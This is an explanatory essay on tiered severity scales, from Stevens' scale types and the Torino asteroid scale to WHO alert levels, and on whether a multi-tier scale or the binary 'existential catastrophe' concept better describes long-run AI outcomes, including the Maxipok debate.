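# Tiered severity scales for hazards, and whether one suits long-run AI outcomes

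## What a tiered severity scale is

A tiered severity scale is a small set of ordered levels, each with a label and a definition, that people use to describe how bad an event is or might be. Forecasters use one for hurricanes, nuclear regulators for accidents, and astronomers for asteroids that could hit the Earth. The steps between levels need not be equal, so the step from level 1 to level 2 may be much smaller than the step from level 4 to level 5.

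Philosophers and AI researchers who discuss the long-run outcomes of advanced AI use tiers less often than two other descriptions. They ask whether an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, or they estimate how much of the future's value would be lost. To see how these descriptions differ from a tier, suppose AI systems come to enforce a world constitution that nobody can ever amend. People live long and comfortable lives under it, but it treats conscious digital minds as property and keeps most of them in poor conditions. A panel concludes that this future will hold 40% of the value of the best achievable one. One official then reports "no existential catastrophe", another reports "level 3" on a scale from 0 to 5, and a third reports a loss of 60% of the achievable value.

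"Existential catastrophe" is a binary concept. Knowing that the constitution falls outside it is enough if a decision depends only on whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe, but a future that had lost nothing would also fall outside it.

A listener who hears "Level 3" knows that the outcome is worse than a 2 and better than a 4. If the scale has good anchors (concrete descriptions or past events that show what belongs in each tier), the listener can also picture roughly what has happened. But two outcomes at opposite ends of the tier get the same label, and the listener can't tell from the number how much worse a 3 is than a 2.

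The 60% figure is a continuous measure, so a listener can compare the constitution with a future that loses 55%, or multiply the loss by a probability. But the figure depends on the panel's opinions about what is valuable and what was achievable, and it suggests more precision than any panel could have. It also doesn't show what went wrong, since mistreated minds, early deaths or galaxies that nobody settled could each account for a 60% loss.

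### Which arithmetic a level permits

From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) attributed the disagreement to the word "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule, and argued that different rules allow different arithmetic. A statistic is legitimate if it still holds when the numerals are replaced with others that preserve everything the rule recorded. This gives four types of scale, and each type also permits every statistic in the rows above it.

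| Type | What the numerals record | Swaps that preserve it | What one may compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one replacement | Counts, the most common class | 1 for floods, 2 for fires |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any replacement that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Severity levels 0 to 5 |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Mean, standard deviation | Calendar dates, degrees Celsius |
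| Ratio | Equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Ratios and percentages of the values | Deaths, impact energy |

A tiered severity scale is ordinal, so one can rank its levels but not meaningfully average them. Suppose policy A is certain to lead to level 3, while policy B has equal chances of leading to level 1 or level 5. The average level is 3 for both. If level 1 is a loss of 1% of the future's value and level 5 is a loss of 100%, B's expected loss is 50.5%. B is then better than A if level 3 is a loss of 60%, but much worse if level 3 is a loss of 20%. The order of the levels and the policies' average levels are the same in both cases, so they don't show which policy is better.

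Some comparisons need only the order of the levels. If one policy is less likely than another to reach level 1 or worse, level 2 or worse, and so on to the top, it is the better policy however the levels are spaced. The median also needs only the order, but it is a poor guide where the worst cases matter most. For example, a policy with a 51% chance of level 1 and a 49% chance of level 5 has a median of 1.

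Stevens was fairly tolerant of psychologists who broke his rules by averaging ordinal scores. He observed that they did it all the time and often got useful results, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Severity scales are poorly suited to averaging because a scale that covers everything from a nuisance to the end of civilization in six levels must have some very large steps. Stevens also ruled out linear interpolation within a class, so a "level 3.4" has no meaning unless someone defines it.

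Statisticians have disputed the whole scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of later work on data analysis. Their objections are a reason not to apply the table's rules to every data set, but they don't justify using the average level in the example, because which policy is better depends on spacing that the levels do not record.

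### What a scale grades

A scale may grade a threat by how much harm it would do, how likely it is, how soon somebody must act, or how sure experts are of their assessment. These are separate things, but people may mean any of them when they call a threat "serious".

Emergency services already grade severity, certainty and urgency separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) is a standard format for public warnings, and the World Meteorological Organization's *CAP Alert Elements* lists the grades a warning can carry. Severity runs from minor to extreme, according to the threat to life and property. Certainty is "likely" for a probability of at least 50% and "possible" for anything below that. Urgency is a separate entry. A flood that will probably submerge a town next week and a gale that is blowing down fences now can therefore get different grades on all three, and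 nobody has to decide which ranks higher overall.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Bostrom (2013) divides the size of a harm into scope and severity. Scope ranges from a single person to a region, the whole world, and finally all, or nearly all, future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. Existential risks have crushing severity and the widest scope. Probability is a third variable, which he leaves out of his diagram of the other two.

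Confidence is the easiest of the four to forget. Bostrom points out that a very low estimate of risk may matter less than the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a fatal mistake. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the analysis is wrong, its overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. A scale that grades only the published probability would put this disaster in the same tier as a well-understood one with the same published probability.

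A rating's meaning also depends on when people make it. Before an event, a rating is a forecast and should include or accompany an estimate of probability, whereas afterwards it only needs to describe how large the event was. The Torino scale, as NASA describes it, grades possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10 by combining their likelihood and consequences. Governments use the *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed in 1990 with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, to rate events at seven levels after they occur. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates future climate risks, but it sorts them under five "reasons for concern" and rates each separately at increasing levels of warming.

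### Existential catastrophe and the share of achievable value

The standard vocabulary for humanity's long-run future is binary. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if life continues, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His fellow philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe, the outcome such a risk threatens, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions cover more than extinction. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) also includes a permanent collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilization survives but has little or no value.

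The word "drastic" is vague, because potential can be lost in different amounts. One of Bostrom's categories is a future in which humanity reaches mature technology in a "dismally" flawed way, by which he means that it realizes only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. He gives no figure for a small part. Ord, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, writes "I leave the thresholds vague", adding only that very little of the potential should remain. The same article proposes the name "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting losses that fall short of this. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains an example, in which a world government lowers the value of civilization by 5% at all future times.

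The philosopher Hilary Greaves has turned the vague word into a symbol. In one of the candidate definitions that Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works through, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E[V | C] is its expected value given the event, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value lost if the event happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if X happens. The event qualifies if its loss is more than a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that would lose 60% as much expected value as extinction is therefore a catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. The binary concept is a severity scale with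 two tiers, and α is the boundary between them, which users of the concept have mostly left unstated.

Greaves uses expected value so that an event can be classed as a catastrophe before its final result is known. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. The takeover is a catastrophe on the day it occurs if expected value counts, but if only the final result counts, nobody can say so for certain at the time, because the regime might still fall. Nearly all long-run AI outcomes raise the same problem. Even after an AI takeover or the adoption of a permanent constitution, most of the consequences lie ahead, so any rating of its severity is still partly a forecast.

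Other authors work with the continuous quantity directly. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define a best feasible future as what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. The value of any other future can then be given as a share of achievable value:

share = (V − V_extinction) / (V_best − V_extinction).

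The best feasible future scores 100%, near-term extinction scores zero, and a future worse than extinction has a negative score. Moorhouse and MacAskill tie these numbers to choices between gambles. A future scores below 50% if an even gamble between the best future and extinction would be preferable to having that future for certain. This supplies the equal intervals that Stevens asked for, but it also commits the panel that gave the unamendable constitution 40% to preferring a coin toss between the best future and human extinction over that constitution. Many people would refuse the toss, and would have to give the constitution a higher score. Forethought also concedes that some reasonable moral views do not allow quantitative comparisons of this kind at all.

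Moorhouse and MacAskill still use tiers here, calling a future "mostly great" if it reaches 50% of the best and a "eutopia" if it reaches 90%. They say there is nothing special about the 50% threshold, because the scale is defined so that a rise from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%. They want the threshold that gives the most relevant information about the value of the future.

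A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value may sound barren, even though the present world with all its harm and pain removed might score no higher.

A percentage also needs a stated baseline. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with the best that was feasible, whereas Greaves's inequality compares it with what people could expect beforehand, so the same outcome can be a loss by one comparison and a gain by the other. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses illustrative numbers close to his own views: a chance of survival above 80%, and a future that averages less than 10% of the best feasible value if humanity survives. If we take 80% and 10% as round figures and count failure to survive as zero, the expected share is about 8%. The constitution's 40% is five times that, so it would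 meet Greaves's definition of an existential eucatastrophe, an event that at least roughly doubles the future's expected value. The official's reported loss of 60% was correct relative to the best feasible future, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a comparison with what people could expect.

A designer of a severity scale for long-run AI outcomes therefore starts with a continuous quantity that nobody can yet measure well and a binary concept that divides it at one vague threshold. The designer must decide whether several thresholds would help people choose between policies better than one or none. If so, the designer must also decide where to put them and whether the levels should record anything besides the size of the loss.

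## Deciding whether two categories are enough

Two categories are enough if the futures within each are so similar that learning more about them wouldn't change anyone's decisions. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, works well only if this is roughly true. Under Maxipok, people who act for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If the unamendable constitution counts as an OK outcome, Maxipok gives nobody a reason to work for the best feasible future instead.

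Bostrom based the rule on how much humanity stands to lose. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", he argued that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk. Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that this argument shows how much humanity's long-term potential matters but doesn't single out existential risk, because many other actions may also affect that potential. For example, a reform that permanently raised the value of civilization by 1% would be worth about as much as cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

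### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, develop this objection, and their longer article *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula for it. They compare an action x with a baseline b in which people simply waste the time or money they control. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The action's impact is then

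(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term, existential impact, comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second, trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

They apply this distinction to their example of a world government that permanently lowers the value of civilization by 5%, through less cultural and moral diversity and more authoritarian control. But the government also removes a 1% chance that a small terrorist group with advanced bioweapons kills everybody this century. Let K_b be 1 and let extinction be worth 0. The government raises P from 0.99 to 1, so its existential impact is +0.01. It lowers K from 1 to 0.95, so its trajectory impact is −0.05. The total is −0.04, and the expected value of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The world government is still the better choice under maxipok, which depends only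 on P.

With these numbers, the government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%. People who disagree about the policy may therefore disagree about either number, and a report that gives only the probability of catastrophe leaves out one of them.

The formula also misses differences between existential catastrophes, because it treats them all as a single state with a single value. Suppose a policy replaces a future of endless mass suffering with one that ends early and painlessly. Both futures are existential catastrophes, so P and K stay the same and the policy has no existential or trajectory impact, even though it prevents an enormous amount of suffering. Someone who cares about that difference needs more than one category for catastrophes, as well as more than one for the futures that avoid them.

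### When Maxipok would be right

*Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad. He adds that the concept is less useful if many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are.

MacAskill and Assadi call their version of this condition Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster at low or near-zero value and at some high value, with little probability in between, and no action can move the future outside the two clusters. The second requirement is needed because even if futures cluster this way today, some available policy might lead somewhere between the clusters. Maxipok then follows if people can change the probability of the bad cluster and differences within a cluster are tiny compared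 with the gap between the two.

They also state Maxipok more precisely, as the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe. "Near-best" could mean 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. The world government case breaks this rule, since rejecting the government is better overall but worse for preventing extinction. A defender of Maxipok therefore has to explain why people will rarely face such choices, and Dichotomy would be one explanation.

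One argument for Dichotomy is that good civilizations tend to get better. Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a civilization good enough to reach 1% of possible value may be good enough to reach 90%.

This could happen because people may get less and less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but a constant amount from each extra unit they spend on doing good. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1000, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goals. The next unit is worth about 1/x to her if she spends it on herself and 1/1000 if she spends it on moral goals, so she spends her first 1,000 units on herself and the rest on moral goals. Moral goals get half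 of her spending if she has 2,000 units and 99.9% if she has a million. A civilization that settles space would be so rich that nearly all of its resources could go to moral goals even if its people had only weak moral motives.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that bad motives may win out. Some people want to live as long as possible, or would want to collect galaxies, and they may never have enough. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their rivalry can absorb any amount of wealth. Others may be strongly motivated by mistaken moral views and fill the galaxy with temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. These examples show that convergence isn't inevitable, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely it is. A defender of Maxipok could accept all of them and still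 expect most civilizations to converge.

A different argument is that value has an upper limit. In one version, the value of a future is f(W), where W is everyone's total wellbeing and f always rises with W but never passes the limit. One such function is tanh, which gives values of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995 for totals of 1, 2 and 3 units. Any large and happy civilization would then be close to the maximum. This view has some intuitive support. If a hundred billion people were wonderfully happy and free, with very little suffering anywhere, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction in exchange for a 0.1% chance of something even better.

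But the cap would have to be in a narrow range, low enough that most surviving futures come near it and high enough that the present world doesn't. If the present world were already near the cap, there would be little to gain from the long-term future. The argument also covers only good futures. A world with ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, so badness has no obvious limit, and the value of bad futures could vary enormously.

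Given that asymmetry, if a utopia around one of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach is already close to the best possible future, then a civilization that filled all of them with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Humanity's survival would then have negative expected value unless the chance of such a civilization is below about one in 10²², a conclusion few defenders of Maxipok would welcome. On that view, a severity scale would need most of its levels below zero.

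The last of the three arguments is that the best uses of resources may be so good that everything else is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". On this argument, a civilization that makes anything else has a future worth close to zero next to the enormously good future of one that makes valorium. They set the threshold for this claim at a thousandth, meaning that uses of resources that are positive but well short of the best must average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

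The evidence on how much better the best experiences are than others is thin. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. They think the guarantee is better, or at least that the choice is unclear, which counts against the best possible experience being a thousand times as good as the best of your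 life.

They are agnostic, which seems right. A ratio of two between a person's top two experiences is far below a thousand, but people didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so human experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

### Divided resources and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and use them for different purposes. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future holds about 30% of the achievable value, which is far from both clusters. The division could last, because a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers came for.

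A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill and Assadi posted their summary, drew the opposite conclusion from divided resources. If space is split among a vast number of groups, their differences average out. If each of 10,000 equal groups had an independent 30% chance of making valorium, nearly all surviving futures would hold between 29% and 31% of the achievable value. Two categories would then be enough, because survival would be worth about 30% and extinction nothing.

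This works only if the groups' choices are independent. If the groups all inherit their values from the same few AI systems, or divide space under the same treaty, a change to those systems or that treaty could move the average from 30% to 40%. If Dichotomy is true, no action can do this.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. If you are uncertain between a theory on which futures cluster at the extremes and one on which they are spread out, your overall distribution gives substantial probability to middling values. Suppose you give half your credence to a theory on which value is either 0 or 1, and half to one on which it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. You would then have a 40% probability that the value is between 0.1 and 0.9.

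They admit that this argument is too simple, because the average also depends on how one theory's units compare with the other's. If the best futures are a thousand times better on the theory with clusters than on the other theory, every future on the other theory looks close to zero when we put both on a common scale, and Dichotomy holds again. They answer that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which the best futures are a hundred thousand times better, unless we think that theory is at least a hundred times less likely, and more weight still to more extreme theories. That is a good reason to distrust this way of comparing theories, but it doesn't supply a better one, so the averaging argument is weaker than the simple version makes it look.

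### Whether smaller changes last

A defender of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue instead that the effects of anything short of a catastrophe fade. Dictatorships fall and values drift, so perhaps only extinction makes a difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports a different rule, which is to maximize the chance that a civilization descended from ours survives. Under that rule, an AI takeover wouldn't count as a failure if the AI systems went on to build a civilization of their own.

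They also think the premise is false, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make institutions permanent. Such a system could enforce a constitution, copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Events before AGI could also have lasting effects if their results persist until it arrives. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive in that time.

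MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In a forum comment, MacAskill gives less than a 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance that something meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization. The second class includes small effects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the probabilities are 1% and 50%, the expected stakes are equal when the average effect in the second class is 2% of the future's value. MacAskill adds that the probability is lower for events with predictable effects, which are the only ones people can use to improve the future on purpose.

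In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", which are events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. People could postpone an irreversible decision, for instance by putting expiry dates in treaties about digital minds or temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They could also try to make the decision go well by keeping power over AGI from falling to a single country or company. "Grand challenge" is also a binary category, but its threshold is much lower than that of existential catastrophe. The world government changes expected value by about 4%, which is forty times the threshold for a grand challenge.

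### What defenders of the binary concept reply

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt says that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes little sense to call it false. Bostrom himself described it as at best a rule of thumb. A heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and the useful comparison is with other heuristics that the same people might have followed. Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions may exist, but not that people who look for them would do better than people who follow Maxipok. The world government case is open to this objection because it stipulates a loss of exactly 5%, while a real government would have only a very rough estimate.

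He also defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. He stresses the word "most" and accepts that a universe split evenly between a good civilization and a bad one would be an exception.

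This is the best reply to MacAskill and Assadi, because it doesn't depend on perfect convergence or a cap on value. But it is an intuition, and where the boundary is placed matters a great deal. If surviving futures average less than 10% of the best feasible value, as in MacAskill's illustrative numbers, then a boundary at 10% of the best could class most of them as catastrophes. "Avoid catastrophe" would then mean "achieve an unusually good future", and few people would understand it that way.

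Another commenter argued that a binary goal is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. OscarD, a participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), similarly argued that preventing extinction is easier to make progress on because it attracts a broader coalition than improving the long-run trajectory. He added that fewer people will therefore work on values, which could make each additional person who does so more useful. MacAskill agreed with this framing.

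The argument is strong for extinction, which every government understands and opposes, but much weaker for existential catastrophe, which also covers permanent dystopias. Governments that agree to prevent dystopias must still agree on what counts as one, and some may see a rival's system as a dystopia.

### How much information the categories preserve

Suppose you have to guess the value of a future on a scale from 0 to 1, and you know only which category it is in. Your best guess is the average for that category. The share of the variance that the categories explain is the fraction by which knowing the category reduces your average squared error.

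In the strictest version of Dichotomy, value is always exactly 0 or exactly 1, so two categories explain all the variation in value and further tiers add nothing.

If value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12, and the variance inside a tier of width w is w²/12. With n equal tiers, w is 1/n, so the tiers explain 1 − 1/n² of the variance, which is 75% for two tiers, 89% for three and 96% for five. A sixth tier adds only about one percentage point, so on this measure there is little reason to use a long scale.

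A binary concept does much worse if its boundary is in the wrong place. A boundary at b leaves b³ + (1 − b)³ of the variance unexplained, so it explains 3b(1 − b). This is 75% for a boundary at 0.5 but 27% for one at 0.1. The boundary at 0.1 reduces the typical error from 0.29 to 0.25, which is hardly better than knowing nothing. A threshold that counts an outcome as a catastrophe only if it loses 90% or more of the best feasible value would put the boundary at 0.1.

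However, assuming an even spread makes equal tiers look better than they should, because good futures seem to be rare, going by MacAskill's numbers. Suppose instead that 90% of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other 10% between 0.1 and 1, so the average is 0.1.

| Categories | Value is only 0 or 1 | Value is spread evenly | Most futures are below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with the boundary at 0.1 | 100% | 27% | 75% |
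| Two, with the boundary at 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| Five equal tiers | 100% | 96% | 96% |

*Share of the variance explained by each set of categories, for three distributions of value.*

A five-tier scale does well whichever distribution is right, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know which one is. A two-category scale with its threshold at 0.1 can be anywhere from perfect to nearly useless, depending on the distribution.

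The calculation assumes that users know the average value of each tier, but a bare label such as "level 3" doesn't tell them that. It also favors scales that separate large absolute differences. In the last column, 91% of futures land in the lowest of the five equal tiers, where futures worth 0.02 and 0.1 get the same label even though the second is five times as good. Somebody who expects most futures to be poor might prefer narrow tiers near the bottom and a wide one at the top, even if that scale explained less of the variance.

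Five tiers also don't solve the world government case as MacAskill and Assadi describe it. Values of 1 and 0.95 both fall in the top tier, so an official who reported only the tier would miss the loss, as would someone following Maxipok. The loss shows up if the outcome is uncertain and officials report a probability for each tier. If surviving futures are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the government reduces the value of each by 5%, about 10.5% of them drop by one tier. With a single boundary at 0.1, only about 0.5% change category. The first change is twenty times as large, though forecasters would struggle to detect either.

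### The World Health Organization's second alarm level

The World Health Organization (WHO) recently added a level to an alert system that had only two categories. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, its director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". On 23 January 2020, the committee advising him on the new coronavirus was divided, and he did not declare an emergency. In its statement, the committee called the choice restrictive and binary, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared the emergency a week later.

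The label also didn't show how severe an emergency was once WHO had declared it. Polio has had the label since 2014, and at the start of 2023 mpox and Covid-19 had it too, although only Covid-19 had shut down much of the world. The director-general had called Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but that word had no legal force under the regulations.

In June 2024 WHO's member states amended the regulations to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing these things. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, as the United States had that July.

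The level that the member states added is above a full emergency. It separates a disease like Covid-19 from one like polio, but it would not have helped in January 2020, when the committee wanted a level below a full emergency for an outbreak that was worrying and still poorly understood. Someone who adds a tier to "existential catastrophe" also has to choose between a level above it, which would separate extinction from a future of endless suffering, and a level below it, which would give the 40% constitution a name.

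WHO kept the category "public health emergency of international concern" when it added "pandemic emergency". Every pandemic emergency is also in the older category, so laws and plans that refer to that category still apply. A scale for long-run AI outcomes could likewise keep "existential catastrophe" for people who need only a yes or no answer.

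## Deciding whether to combine probability and damage: the Torino asteroid scale

WHO's levels are for outbreaks that have already begun. A scale for events that may never happen can either include probability in the level or leave it to a separate estimate. The Torino scale, which rates possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10, includes probability in the level.

### How an asteroid gets its level

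Astronomers know a newly discovered asteroid's orbit only roughly, so they calculate the impact probability, p, as the share of orbits fitting their observations that would hit the Earth on a particular date. They also estimate the impact energy, E, in megatons of TNT, from the asteroid's speed and mass. The speed is easy to calculate, but they usually have to infer the mass from the asteroid's brightness.

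These two numbers give a point on a chart of probability against energy, and boundaries divide the chart into regions, one for each level. Some boundaries are fixed probabilities (1% and 99%) or fixed energies (1, 100 and 100,000 megatons). The others are sloping lines along which S = E × p^1.5 is constant. The levels are as follows.

| Level | Color | Probability | Other conditions | Possible damage |
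|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Any | E below 1, or S below 0.0001 | Little or none, or almost no chance of a collision |
| 1 | Green | Below 1% | E at least 1, S from 0.0001 to 0.1 | Not specified |
| 2 | Yellow | Below 1% | S from 0.1 to 100 | Not specified |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% to 99% | E from 1 to 100 | Local |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% to 99% | E at least 100, S below 100 | Regional |
| 5 | Orange | 1% to 99% | E below 100,000, S at least 100 | Regional |
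| 6 | Orange | Below 1% | S at least 100 | Global |
| 7 | Orange | 1% to 99% | E at least 100,000 | Global |
| 8 | Red | 99% or more | E from 1 to 100 | Local |
| 9 | Red | 99% or more | E from 100 to 100,000 | Regional |
| 10 | Red | 99% or more | E at least 100,000 | Global |

The lines slope because large impacts are much rarer than small ones. A one-in-100,000 chance is far below the yearly chance of a 10-megaton impact from any source, about one in 200, but roughly twenty times the yearly chance of a 1-million-megaton impact. An asteroid's level therefore depends partly on how its predicted chance of impact compares with the usual chance of an impact that large.

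Levels 8 to 10 are only for collisions that are practically certain, so within the red zone the level depends on energy alone. Level 10 has no upper limit, so it would cover both a 100,000-megaton impact and one of about 100 million megatons, like the impact that helped kill off the dinosaurs.

Any impact below 1 megaton is at level 0, even if it is certain to happen. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 released about half a megaton, so it would have been at level 0 if anyone had detected it beforehand. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

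The next table shows three asteroids at increasing probabilities of collision. At a typical density and a speed of 17 kilometers per second, they would be about 60 meters, 280 meters and 2.8 kilometers across.

| Energy | Level and the probability at which it begins |
|---|---|
| 10 megatons | 1 from 0.046%, 3 from 1%, 8 from 99% |
| 1,000 megatons | 1 from 0.0022%, 2 from 0.22%, 4 from 1%, 5 from 22%, 9 from 99% |
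| 1 million megatons | 1 from 0.00002%, 2 from 0.0022%, 6 from 0.22%, 7 from 1%, 10 from 99% |

None of them passes through every level, and the smallest jumps from 3 to 8. The numbering also reflects judgments that people might dispute. For example, a 0.3% chance of a global catastrophe is at level 6, while a 98% chance of losing a city is only at level 3. A designer who combines probability with damage has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and most users will see only the resulting level.

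### New words for the same levels

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, proposed a "hazard index" from 0 to 5 in 1995. In Salon's *why do the odds of asteroids hitting earth keep fluctuating* (2025), he recalls that it drew plenty of discussion but little enthusiasm. After consulting other astronomers and science journalists, he extended the scale to 10 and described what each group of levels called for. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted this version in 1999 at a meeting in Torino, Italy.

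In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel acknowledged that there is no perfect way to turn a prediction with several dimensions into a single number. He recommended that astronomers always give the date of the encounter with the level, because nobody can judge the urgency of a threat from the level alone.

Critics soon complained that the scale was frightening people, the opposite of what Binzel had intended. The problem was mostly the wording. Level 1 was for "events meriting careful monitoring". Binzel explained in Rayl's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (2005) that to astronomers this meant only that they shouldn't ignore the object. The public took it to mean that scientists were worried and were trying to find out whether everyone was going to die. Levels 2 to 4 were for events "meriting concern", but the description didn't make clear whose.

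After about a year of consultation, Binzel and other astronomers published new descriptions of the scale's levels in late 2004 and publicized them in April 2005. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, they did not change the calculation. They now described level 1 as "a routine discovery" and levels 2 to 4 as "meriting attention by astronomers".

The new descriptions also consider the time until the encounter, which isn't used to calculate the level. NASA recommends that the public and officials pay attention to an asteroid at level 3 or 4 if the encounter is less than ten years away. It suggests that governments may need contingency plans for an asteroid at level 5 if the encounter is less than ten years away, or at level 6 if it is less than thirty years away. Binzel had followed the complaints about the US Department of Homeland Security's color-coded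 terrorism alerts, which didn't tell people what to do. He told Rayl that he had treated those complaints as if they were about his own scale.

The asteroid now called Apophis was an early test. In December 2004 it reached level 4, still the highest of any asteroid, with up to a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days astronomers found it in older images and ruled out that collision. Binzel pointed out that the new description of level 4 presents a drop in level as the most likely outcome. But an asteroid with a 2.7% chance of hitting will nearly always miss, so the episode shows little about whether the new wording reassured anybody.

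One of the new phrases also fits only part of its level. According to NASA's description of level 3, new observations will most likely move the asteroid down to level 0. That is right for an impact probability of 3%, but level 3 extends to 99%, so an asteroid with a 90% chance of destroying a city would come with the same reassuring forecast.

### The Palermo scale

Astronomers who track many possible impacts need finer distinctions than the public does. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) thought the Torino scale was suitable for its purpose and needed to be simple, but they objected to using it to decide which asteroids deserve telescope time.

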